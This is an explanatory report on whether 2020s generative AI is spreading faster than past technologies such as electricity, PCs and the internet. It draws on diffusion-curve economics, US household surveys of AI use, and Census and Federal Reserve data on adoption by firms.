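# Does 2020s AI follow or break the patterns of past technologies? The evidence so far

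## What patterns did past technologies follow, and what would break them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest in a line of technologies, including the steam engine, electricity, the computer and the internet, that people have expected to change the whole economy. Economists have long records of how the earlier technologies spread, what they cost and when they raised output. These records are now the usual yardstick for AI in the 2020s, especially generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Some writers expect AI to follow the same patterns and spread through the economy over decades. Others think certain features of AI will make its history different. The dispute is hard to settle without describing the past patterns precisely enough to tell whether AI departs from them.

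Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out these three criteria in the 1990s in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, with the steam engine and the electric motor as past examples and semiconductors and computers as the current examples at the time.

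Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, applied the tests to American data on electricity and information technology. Electricity did better on wide use, because manufacturing sectors adopted it at much the same time, whereas computers and software spread quickly in some sectors and barely entered others until after 1985. Computers improved far faster. Relative to consumer prices in general, the price of electricity fell about tenfold over the twentieth century, or a little over 2 percent a year, while the price of computing fell about ten-thousandfold in the century's last four decades, or roughly 20 percent a year. Patents per head surged in both eras, more steeply in the computer era. Jovanovic and Rousseau also caution that most technologies have each of the three properties to some degree, so no sharp line separates general-purpose technologies from the rest.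 That caution applies to any claim about AI.

The label matters mainly for what it implies about growth. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth while it spreads, and the effect fades once the market is saturated. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), name two kinds of innovation with longer-lasting effects: general-purpose technologies, whose continued improvement leads to new rounds of adoption, and inventions that make research itself more efficient. One technology can be both. An AI that passed all three tests would therefore be following precedent, so a claim that it breaks with the past has to rest on more than passing them.

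### Diffusion and the logistic curve

The best-documented regularity concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through people, firms or countries over time. Plotted against the calendar, the share of adopters usually traces an S: a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. The classic case is hybrid corn, seed from a controlled crossing of inbred lines, which outyielded ordinary corn by some 15 to 20 percent. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed, state by state and year by year, and fitted to it the logistic curve:

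P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the share of acreage under hybrid seed in year t, and K is the ceiling where the curve levels off. b sets how fast the share moves towards that ceiling, and a shifts the curve earlier or later without changing its shape. The share grows at a rate of bP(1 − P/K), so growth depends on both how much adoption has already happened and how much room remains. Growth is fastest when P is half of K.

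In Iowa, hybrid corn's adoption curve had a slope (b) of 1.02 and a ceiling (K) of 100 percent of corn acreage. In Georgia, the slope was 0.50 and the ceiling was 80 percent. Griliches (1960), *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, gave a rule of thumb that acreage takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling at a slope of 1.0, and eight years at 0.5. Iowa's farmers had 6 percent of their corn acreage in hybrids in 1935 and 90 percent in 1940. Georgia reached a tenth of its ceiling only in about 1948, twelve years after Iowa. The South was later partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South did not appear until the middle 1940s.

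The curves fitted well, but Griliches used them to summarize the data and did not claim that a law of nature lay behind them. He found the ceiling by eye, trying values of K until the points fell on a straight line on logistic graph paper, which was possible because most of the transition had already taken place. Data from a technology's first years can show how fast adoption is growing but very little about its ceiling, because while P is small next to K, the factor (1 − P/K) is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential. If 2 percent of possible users have adopted, a technology with a ceiling of 20 percent grows at 0.90 times b and one with a ceiling of 100 percent grows at 0.98 times b, a difference that ordinary survey error would hide.

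There are several competing explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. Information may spread from users to non-users, as an infection does. Firms may differ in what they stand to gain, so each adopts when its own benefits exceed its costs. Or people may wait for others to take the risk first. *How do new technologies diffuse?* (2026), from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, notes that the curve fits past data without explaining what drives adoption, and that many innovations spread in uneven bursts as improved versions replace old ones.

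### Speed, cost, productivity and limits

Later technologies have generally reached countries sooner after being invented. The usual measure is the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, estimated an average lag of 44 years across 25 technologies, ranging from 121 years for steam and motor ships to 7 for the internet. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), extended the series to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found that the lag fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 for post-2000 ones. Some of this decline may arise because recent technologies haven't existed long enough to show long lags. A technology invented in 1983, for example, can't yet have a lag of a century.

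The trend has exceptions too. Electric vehicles have a long lag for such a recent technology, which WIPO attributes to their need for charging networks and grid capacity. American households also didn't adopt the personal computer noticeably faster than an earlier generation adopted electricity, counting from 1971 for the computer and 1894 for electricity, even though computing was getting cheaper much faster. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the effort of learning to use a computer held people back. They also raise the possibility that firms waited to buy because prices were falling rapidly.

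Costs generally fall as producers gain experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. It cannot be calculated from prices over time alone, such as those for electricity and computing. A technology may become cheap quickly because producers learn a great deal from each doubling, or because the doublings happen quickly.

Productivity gains from past technologies came late. Growth in American output per hour was lower in the early phase of both the electric and computer eras than in the decades just before. In the electric era, growth began to rise only after 1915, some twenty years in, as machines with their own motors spread and centralised power grids became common. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stalls while firms invest in reorganising and then climbs. The computer era is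 weaker evidence for the pattern than the electric era, because the slowdown of the late twentieth century had begun more than a decade before the microprocessor appeared in 1971.

Finally, growth ended at a physical or economic limit. Seed producers could in principle multiply their output exponentially, but they could not sell seed for more acres than farmers planted with corn. Economics set a lower limit in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where hybrids had levelled off at only 30 to 60 percent of corn acreage by 1959. Yields there were so low and variable that the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land. Griliches observed that economic ceilings can move when better hybrids arrive or the market for corn improves. A technology can also decline when a rival replaces it. Steam's share of power in American factories rose and fell within fifty or sixty years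 as electricity took over.

### Two meanings of "break"

The claim that AI breaks the pattern can mean that AI follows the same curve faster or that its curve has a different shape. In the first case, b is larger or the curve begins sooner after the invention. Iowa's corn followed a faster curve than Georgia's in this sense, but the kind of technological change was the same. Familiar events would come earlier, and the curve would still flatten. In the second case, no choice of a and b would reproduce the curve. The ceiling might keep rising as the technology approaches it, or percentage growth might speed up as the technology advances, whereas in a logistic curve it slows. The old record would then be a poor guide to what comes next.

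A break in shape is hard to establish because many past technologies did not follow a logistic curve. Comin and Mestieri recount a test on 3,921 pairings of a technology with a country, mostly using measures of how much the country used the technology, such as electricity generated per head. The logistic fitted badly in 53 percent of the pairings, and in more than a thousand the ceiling kept growing. On a logarithmic scale, such series typically rise steeply at first and then bend towards a steady rate of growth. Total AI use could therefore keep growing without levelling off and still fit past patterns, unless its percentage growth rate kept climbing for years.

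Either kind of comparison also depends on three choices about measurement, and a careless choice can produce a break or conceal one.

The most obvious choice is the start date. Thomas Edison produced his light bulb in 1879, the Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882, and the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up in 1894. Nearly 70 percent of American households had electricity by 1929, 35 years after Niagara and 50 after the bulb. Instead of choosing an event, Jovanovic and Rousseau start counting when a technology reaches 1 percent of use in the median industry, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. For AI, the count could start with the machine-learning systems of past decades, with the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, or with the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Starting with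 ChatGPT leaves out the years of experiment, so a fair comparison would have to leave them out for electricity as well.

Adoption curves also depend on the unit counted. A country counts as an adopter from the first recorded use within its borders, a firm perhaps when a single employee uses the technology, and a person after one try. The curve for countries will nearly always run ahead of the others. Even for a single technology, two measures can differ. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried it ran ahead of the share of acreage planted with it. Comparing the share of people who have used AI with the share of firms that had computers would mix units in the same way.

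The last choice is whether to count only how many people have adopted a technology or also how much they use it, known as intensity of use. Card payments per head, for example, equal the share of people with a card multiplied by the payments each cardholder makes, and the two factors need not move together. Comin and Mestieri found that the average country, after adoption, used technologies at about 54 percent of the level of Western countries. They also convert such gaps into years. Uruguay in 1990 generated as much electricity per head as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years, though electricity had reached Uruguay long before. A technology can thus arrive everywhere quickly while use in some countries remains decades behind. Fink and colleagues find roughly this pattern for older technologies. Adoption lags shortened while gaps in intensity widened, with signs of narrowing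 only for the most recent technologies.

### Claimed mechanisms and their signs

Writers who expect AI to break from past patterns point to six mechanisms. The most modest is that AI reaches users over existing infrastructure. Electricity needed wires to every house and cars needed roads, but anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a chatbot. This has happened before, as radio and television sets spread quickly once broadcast networks existed. Existing infrastructure also affects first use far more than intensity of use, because a fast connection doesn't help a firm change its procedures.

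If the cost of AI fell unusually fast, AI would be worth using for more tasks. To count as unusual, the decline would have to be faster than that of computing, whose cost fell about 20 percent a year for four decades. Unusually fast capability growth is a separate claim about what the best system can do at any price, and testing it requires a measure with no built-in maximum. Scores on a fixed test marked out of 100 must level off near 100 even if the underlying ability keeps growing, just as the adoption of hybrid corn had to level off once it covered all the corn acreage. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

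As a tool of invention, AI would raise the output of research in other fields. This too has precedents. Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing", and computers already help chemists design drugs. AI would break the pattern only if its effect on research were larger or broader than that of computers.

Electricity helped engineers build better generators, but people still had to do the engineering. If AI systems came to do most of the research that produces their successors, each advance could make the next one arrive sooner. This feedback loop would appear in the data as a shortening doubling time. A constant doubling time, however short, is ordinary exponential growth and not evidence of the loop.

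The remaining mechanism is software workers that can be copied. Adding machines to a fixed workforce normally yields less and less extra output, because each worker can mind only so many. A person also takes about two decades to raise and educate. If a program could do a whole job, a firm could add workers by buying computers, and a shortage of people would no longer limit the returns to investment. Growth in output might then stay high for as long as firms could build and power the machines. The program would have to do the whole job, because one that does nine-tenths of the work still needs a person for the rest, and the supply of people remains the constraint.

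| Mechanism | Kind of break | Sign to expect in the data | Ordinary explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery over installed infrastructure | Same curve, faster | Very short adoption lags in nearly all connected countries; first use by individuals well ahead of earlier technologies at the same age | Free or subsidised access while suppliers compete for users |
| Unusually fast cost decline | Same curve, faster | The price of a fixed standard of performance falls by well over 20 percent a year for many years | Suppliers selling below cost |
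| Unusually fast capability growth | Faster; different shape if growth never slows | An unbounded measure of ability grows faster than comparable measures did for computers | Spending that rises faster than the economy can sustain |
| AI as a tool of invention | Faster; different shape if growth stays higher | More discoveries that hold up in use, per researcher and per dollar, across many fields | More papers or patents without more discoveries |
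| AI improving AI | Different shape | Doubling times for capability shorten while human research effort and computing power grow no faster than before | More researchers, more chips, or a change of test |
| Software workers that can be copied | Different shape | Output rises in exposed occupations while employment falls; labour's share of national income drops; growth in total output leaves its long-run range | A recession, or earlier overhiring, in the same occupations |

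These signs would appear at different times. Use can change within months, but productivity effects come only after firms reorganise, which took about twenty years with electricity. Weak productivity figures in AI's early years would therefore fit both the historical pattern and a break from it that had not yet had time to show. Fast adoption would also fit both.

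## Are people taking up AI faster than PCs and the internet?

The closest comparison between AI and earlier technologies uses a survey question about computers. In October 1984, interviewers for the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly labour force survey, first asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" Forty years later, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked almost the same question about generative AI for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in *Management Science* in 2026. Both surveys count individual adults, so the units match.

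The data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. It has included questions on generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Respondents read a definition of generative AI with examples such as ChatGPT, then say whether they use it for their job and whether they use it outside their job. Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user, however rarely they use it.

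The Real-Time Population Survey draws its respondents from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, recruited online, who may be keener on technology than other Americans. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match the government survey on age, education, occupation and other traits, but weighting can't correct for enthusiasm. A Pew Research Center survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access gives similar results. In February 2024, 27 percent of Pew's respondents aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 29 percent reported using it in the second half of that year, and a few months' growth could explain the gap. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* estimates that 47 percent of US adults had used a language model by November 2024, close to the Real-Time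 Population Survey's figure of 46 percent for that month.

### The readings so far

The share of adults using generative AI rose from 45 percent in August 2024 to 62 percent in May 2026. Over the same period, the share of workers using it on the job rose from 33 to 45 percent, despite a dip to 31 percent in November 2024. These figures come from two quarterly series by Bick and colleagues, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. A much smaller share of firms, about 18 percent, reported using AI at the end of 2025, according to Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

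Many articles still give 39 percent as the rate of generative AI use in August 2024, because Bick and colleagues first published that number. Their original questionnaire began by asking whether people had heard of generative AI, and anyone who answered no skipped the rest. In August 2025 they tested this design by randomly assigning respondents to two versions. One group got the original order, while the other was first asked about use, and non-users then chose a reason from a list that included never having heard of it. Bick and colleagues report that 79.6 percent of the first group had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4 percent of the second. Among people who had heard of it, the two groups used it at similar rates, so the old order had missed users as well as non-users. Some respondents may have answered no because they guessed it would shorten the survey.

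Bick and colleagues then reweighted the 2024 answers, which raised the estimates by 5 to 6 percentage points. This assumes that the bias was as large in 2024 as in 2025. As support, they note that awareness under the old question order was 79.4 percent in August 2024, almost the same as a year later. But an earlier version of the paper gave 74.5 percent for August and November 2024 combined, so the bias may have been less steady. The correction still makes the comparison with computers fairer, because the 1984 survey began its computer questions by asking about use and had no awareness question to screen people out.

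A widely cited figure of 53 percent for "global" adoption is credited to a Harvard project whose data come from this same survey. The survey covers only the United States (Project on Workforce, *Generative AI Usage at Work and Home*, 2024). The American share was 52 percent in May 2025 and 55 percent in August 2025, so 53 percent is a plausible mid-2025 figure for working-age Americans but a poor estimate for the world. In a six-country survey in April 2024, 18 percent of Americans used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with fewer than 10 percent of people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan and the United Kingdom.

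American adoption has already slowed. It went from almost nothing to 45 percent in the 21 months between ChatGPT's release and August 2024, then gained 17 points in the next 21 months, a fairly steady ten points a year. This would fit an S-curve past its steepest stretch, though no survey in this series covers the first 21 months and the ceiling is unknown.

### Lining up the start dates

Bick and colleagues compare the three technologies by counting years from each one's first mass-market product. For the PC they use the IBM PC, released in August 1981 and the first computer to sell more than a million units. For the internet they use April 1995, when the National Science Foundation opened the network to commercial traffic. For generative AI they use ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These dates are defensible, although the researchers chose them partly by asking ChatGPT to name the first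 mass-market product of each kind.

By share of adults, AI has spread much faster than PCs or the internet did. The St. Louis Fed calculated in its post *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that the internet took about five years and the PC about 12 to reach the level AI had reached in under two. In 1984, about three years after the PC's launch, 20 percent of adults had adopted it. AI had reached 58 percent at the same age, in February 2026.

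The table shows how much the result depends on the start date. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an earlier language model, GPT-3, in 2020.

| Technology | Start of the count | Share of adults using it | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | IBM PC, 1981 | 20% | 3 |
| PC | Apple II and two rivals, 1977 | 20% | 7 |
| Internet | Commercial traffic, 1995 | 20% | 2 |
| Internet | Commercial traffic, 1995 | about 60% | 6 to 7 |
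| AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 45% | just under 2 |
| AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 62% | 3.5 |
| AI | GPT-3, 2020 | 45% | about 4 |
| AI | GPT-3, 2020 | 62% | about 6 |

AI spread faster than the PC under every choice in the table. Its lead over the internet shrinks from about three years to at most one if the count begins with GPT-3. Counting from the transformer in 2017, AI would have taken about nine years to reach 62 percent, longer than the internet. But if AI's start date moves earlier, the internet's should too, since universities and researchers were using the internet long before 1995. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, notes that Google was reportedly using transformers in its search engine, which had billions of users, before ChatGPT existed. If using that search engine counts as using AI, adoption was already enormous by 2022 and the comparison is no longer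 meaningful.

### Free access on devices people already own

PCs were expensive in 1984, and a household that wanted the internet in 1995 needed a modem and a subscription. But most people could try ChatGPT for free on a phone or computer they already had. By 2022, 96.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access.

If free access explains AI's lead, the lead should be largest where individuals would otherwise pay, and the data fit this. In the version of the paper with the original weights, 34 percent of adults used AI outside work after two years, while 5 percent used a PC at home after three. At work, where employers bought the computers, 27 percent used AI and 25 percent used a PC. Differences in the survey questions explain a little of the gap outside work, because the AI question covers use anywhere, including on a phone, and the 1984 PC question covered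 only use at home.

AI and the PC were earlier tied in adoption at work, but AI is now ahead. When each was about three years and two months old, which for the PC was in 1984, 43 percent of workers were using AI on the job, compared with 25 percent for the PC. Bick and colleagues point out that equal or higher adoption doesn't imply equal benefit. A worker will try a free tool for a small gain, whereas an employer had to expect a large gain before paying for a PC.

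Early users of AI and PCs were much alike. For both technologies, workers with a degree were about twice as likely to be users as those without one, and workers under 50 were ahead of older ones. But men lead in AI use by 7.5 percentage points, whereas women led in PC use by 6 points in 1984, largely because secretaries took up computers early. AI use is also spread more evenly across occupations. In 1984, more than 90 percent of workers in computer and mathematical occupations used a PC, compared with under 10 percent in most manual occupations. In August 2024, 49 percent of computer and mathematical workers and 22 percent of manual workers used AI.

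Comparing ChatGPT with other apps holds access roughly constant, since most of them were also free to try on a device people already owned. ChatGPT reached 100 million users worldwide within about two months, years faster than Instagram. Epoch found only two apps that plausibly got there faster, the game Pokémon Go, whose figure counts downloads, and the social network Threads. Free access therefore explains much of AI's lead over the PC and the internet but not its lead over most apps.

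ChatGPT had 110 million users in January 2024, about 350 million in December 2024 and 500 million by April 2025, according to press reports that Epoch collected. OpenAI itself reported over 300 million weekly users in December 2024. The number of paying users grew more slowly, from 6 million to 20 million, so their share of the total fell from about 5.5 to 4 percent.

### Was adoption already speeding up?

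American households adopted new technologies faster and faster over the twentieth century, so AI's speed may partly continue a trend. Epoch looked at household technologies from electricity onwards that eventually reached 70 percent of US homes, and fitted trend lines to the time each took to reach 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent. The time to reach 70 percent fell from around 40 years for technologies of about 1900 to around 17 years for those of about 2000. Extending the lines gives a technology from 2022 about 8 years to reach 10 percent, 10.5 to reach 30 percent, 12 to reach 50 percent and 13 to reach 70 percent.

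AI passed 50 percent of American adults in about two and a half years, roughly a fifth of the time predicted from Epoch's chart for a technology introduced in 2022. That prediction is probably too short, for two reasons, so AI's real lead is larger, if anything. First, the chart counts households, and one computer makes a whole household an adopter, whereas the AI surveys count each person. Second, the chart includes only technologies that had reached 70 percent adoption by 2005, when the data end, so the newer ones it includes are those that spread quickly. The internet was left out because it had not yet reached 70 percent.

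Almost all of AI's lead, however, comes from how quickly it reached 10 percent of adults. The trend lines predict about five years between 10 and 70 percent. AI passed 10 percent of American adults between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and April 2024, when 18 percent were using ChatGPT weekly. If use grows by ten points a year, it would reach 70 percent in early 2027. The rise from 10 to 70 percent would then have taken between three and a little over four years, slightly faster than the trend.

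AI is off trend mainly in how quickly it went from launch to use by 10 percent of the population. This early stage is the only one that did not get shorter over the century, since Epoch's fitted time to 10 percent is flat or slightly rising. It is also the stage where the start date and free access matter most. The internet, counted from 1995, also skipped most of this stage, reaching 20 percent in two years.

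### How much people use it

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the share of US work hours in which workers used generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of workers who had used it in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent, and workers' estimates of the time it saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of all work hours. Dividing hours by users gives about 14.5 percent of a weekly user's hours at the start and 16 percent at the end. By this rough arithmetic, most of the growth in hours came from new users, and existing users used it only slightly more. All of these figures rely on people's own estimates of their time.

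Counts of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, suggest a much steeper rise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October 2024 that token volume across its systems had grown fiftyfold in about a year, while ChatGPT's users grew about threefold. Epoch infers that use per person may have risen up to twentyfold. But the total may include programs that call the models automatically, and longer answers raise the total even if no one uses AI more.

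The most detailed evidence on depth concerns particular tasks. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers their occupation and showed them the ten activities that O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, implies are most important for it. O*NET lists roughly 2,000 work activities, too many to ask each worker about. Workers ticked the activities they performed, then those for which they regularly used AI. The survey covered nearly 14,000 workers in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026. The adoption rate for a task is the share of the people doing it who use AI for it.

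AI has reached most occupations, but for most tasks only a minority of workers use it. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026), the researchers' summary of their own work, more than 80 percent of occupations and more than 40 percent of tasks have at least a fifth of workers using AI. A majority of workers use it in 40 percent of occupations, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks have majority use. The highest rates, both 61 percent, are for reading documents to gather technical information and preparing research reports. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or present a menu. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, workers use it for different parts of the job.

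Conversation logs from AI companies cover only people who use AI, and they rarely record the user's occupation. The task in a conversation doesn't reliably show the occupation either. Software that sorted ChatGPT conversations into O*NET tasks classified more than 15 percent of them as editing written material, but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list that task. Most people edit as part of another task, such as drafting a contract.

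The survey also provides a test of exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Depending on the score, they account for between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7 and 44 percent across tasks. Only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, compared with a predicted 61 percent, probably because they handle private records and mistakes can have serious consequences. Special education teachers (71 percent) and laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49 percent) use it at about twice the predicted rate. Some of these figures must rest on few respondents, so the general pattern of errors is more reliable than the figure for any single occupation.

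Exposure scores are even worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI, because people who do similar work differ widely in their use of it. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference, but experience seems to explain more. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs suit it are more likely to use it outside work too. Bick and colleagues think workers have to put in effort once to learn the tool, then find further uses easily. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggested that the need for similar effort slowed households' adoption of the PC. If Bick and colleagues are right, use per worker should keep rising for years after the share of people who use AI levels off.

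## Why do firms use AI less than their workers do?

In late 2025, about 18 percent of American firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. Allen compared these figures in a note for the Federal Reserve and attributed most of the apparent contradiction to differences in who each survey sampled and what it counted. Census data published a month later suggest that these differences explain less of the gap than he thought.

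The 18 percent comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 1.2 million employers outside farming. The Bureau divides them into six panels and questions each every 12 weeks, so new results come out every two weeks (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The 41 percent comes from the household survey that also supplied the comparison with PCs. The 78 percent comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives every month. In November 2025, 1,032 executives answered its first questions about AI.

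### Counting firms or counting jobs

Each firm counts equally in the Census figure, whether it is a two-person bakery or a national retailer. The executive figure is employment-weighted, so each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees. The table below applies both methods to the same answers. The shares of firms and jobs come from Allen. The rates of AI use come from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* by the software developer Willison (2026), who averaged six Census surveys up to October 4, 2026. The rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees is an unweighted average of his four smallest size classes.

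| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% | 21.5 | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All firms | | | | about 23 | about 34 |

Firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most. They employ 56.2% of all workers but make up less than 1% of firms. Their 40.7% adoption rate therefore adds 22.9 percentage points to the employment-weighted rate, but almost nothing to the rate that counts every firm equally.

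In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census Bureau economists Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. A similar gap existed in 2018, before chatbots were widely used. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues found that fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of five AI-related technologies that year, but just over 18 percent did when weighted by employment.

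Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure and the executives' figure. No choice of weights could account for the rest, because even very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the heaviest users in the Census data, had employment-weighted use of only 60 to 70 percent.

### What the surveys ask, and who answers

Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the surveys ask different questions. The Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks, and gives examples such as machine learning and voice recognition. The Atlanta Fed asks executives about seven kinds of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and text generation, and counts a firm that uses any of them. Such a list can remind people of uses they would otherwise forget, and it covers much more than chatbots. By this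 measure, 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI, but only 54 percent worked at firms that used large language models. The other 24 percent worked at firms that used only other kinds of AI. Allen adds that businesses used to an older, narrower Census question may still take the new one to mean substantial use.

Survey results also depend on who answers. An executive may know more about a firm's technology than whoever fills in the Census form, and in late 2025 about a tenth of Census respondents didn't know whether their firm used AI. But executives may also feel pressure to say they are using AI. Only about 10 percent of businesses responded to the Census survey, although that came to some 117,000 responses over the winter.

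Figures from less representative samples vary widely. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs found that 86 percent of small-business owners who had been through its own entrepreneurship programme used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but that figure covers only customers of the payments company Ramp.

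A firm counts as a user if anyone there uses AI for the business, so if firms' and workers' answers are consistent, the share of people employed at AI-using firms should be higher than the share who use AI themselves. The executives' figure of 54 percent for language models is higher than the workers' 41 percent, but the Census Bureau's figure for firms, 32 percent, is lower.

The Census Bureau also asked whether employees used AI in their tasks, and firms with 41 percent of all jobs said yes. That matches the household figure, but both could be right only if everybody at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. More likely, many people use AI at firms whose Census respondents don't know about it or don't think it counts. The household survey may also run high because it relies on an online panel, and it includes public employees, whom the Census survey leaves out.

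Some of this unofficial use appears in the Census data. Employees used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5 percent of firms, workers used AI although the firm had not adopted it. Workers had less chance to do this with earlier technologies such as the electric motor, which a machinist could not bring to work.

### The Census series since 2023

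The Census Bureau has asked about AI since September 2023 but has changed the question twice. Until November 2025, it asked about AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau meant this wording to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then broadened the question to cover "any of its business functions". From October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the form asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI.

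Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from a consultancy that republishes the Census figures, gives every reading since the question was broadened.

| Two weeks ending | Question asks about | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3 to 5%, depending on firm size |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| November 16, 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
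| May 3, 2026 | Any business function | 19.5% |
| October 4, 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| October 18, 2026 | "Super Intelligence", any business function | 24.2% |
| November 1, 2026 | "Super Intelligence", any business function | 25.0% |

The September 2025 figure is calculated from Allen's report that the rate had risen by 3.9 points, or 68 percent, in a year. Almost all of the jump to 17.3 percent two months later must come from the new wording. The percentage increase was largest in manufacturing, at 159 percent, compared with 47 percent in professional services. This would make sense if manufacturers were using AI in the office and not on the production line. The October 2026 rewording has had no obvious effect so far.

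The old question also made adoption seem to have stalled. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted rate had fallen to 11 percent and reported a sharp drop among the largest firms. Measured by the broader question, use at firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October.

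AI use is also growing faster among all firms. The share using it rose by 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to May 3, 2026, and by 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks. Single readings are noisy, but the latest rise is too large to be noise. American adults' use of AI is now growing more slowly than in its first two years, so firms appear to be earlier on their S-curve than individuals.

### What firms do with it

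Most firms that use AI use it for a few things. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau added questions about 15 business functions. Bonney and colleagues report that about 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer. Among firms using AI, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in information technology. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses.

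Employees' use was similarly narrow. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85 percent reported using it for writing or editing, 50 percent for finding information or technical help, and 47 percent for analysing documents. Of these firms, 65 percent reported three tasks or fewer. Two-thirds of firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks and did not replace any or create new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

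Executives spend little time using AI themselves. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, using the Atlanta Fed's survey for the American firms. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. More than two-thirds of the executives used it in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours. American employees averaged about 1.8 hours, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

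Given such limited use, it is not surprising that 89 percent of executives saw no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent saw none on employment. Averaged over all the firms, executives reported a productivity gain of 0.29 percent and expected 1.4 percent over the next three years. These figures are opinions, since few firms can separate the effect of AI on sales from everything else that changed. But executives may feel pressure to talk AI up, so they probably would not have hidden large gains.

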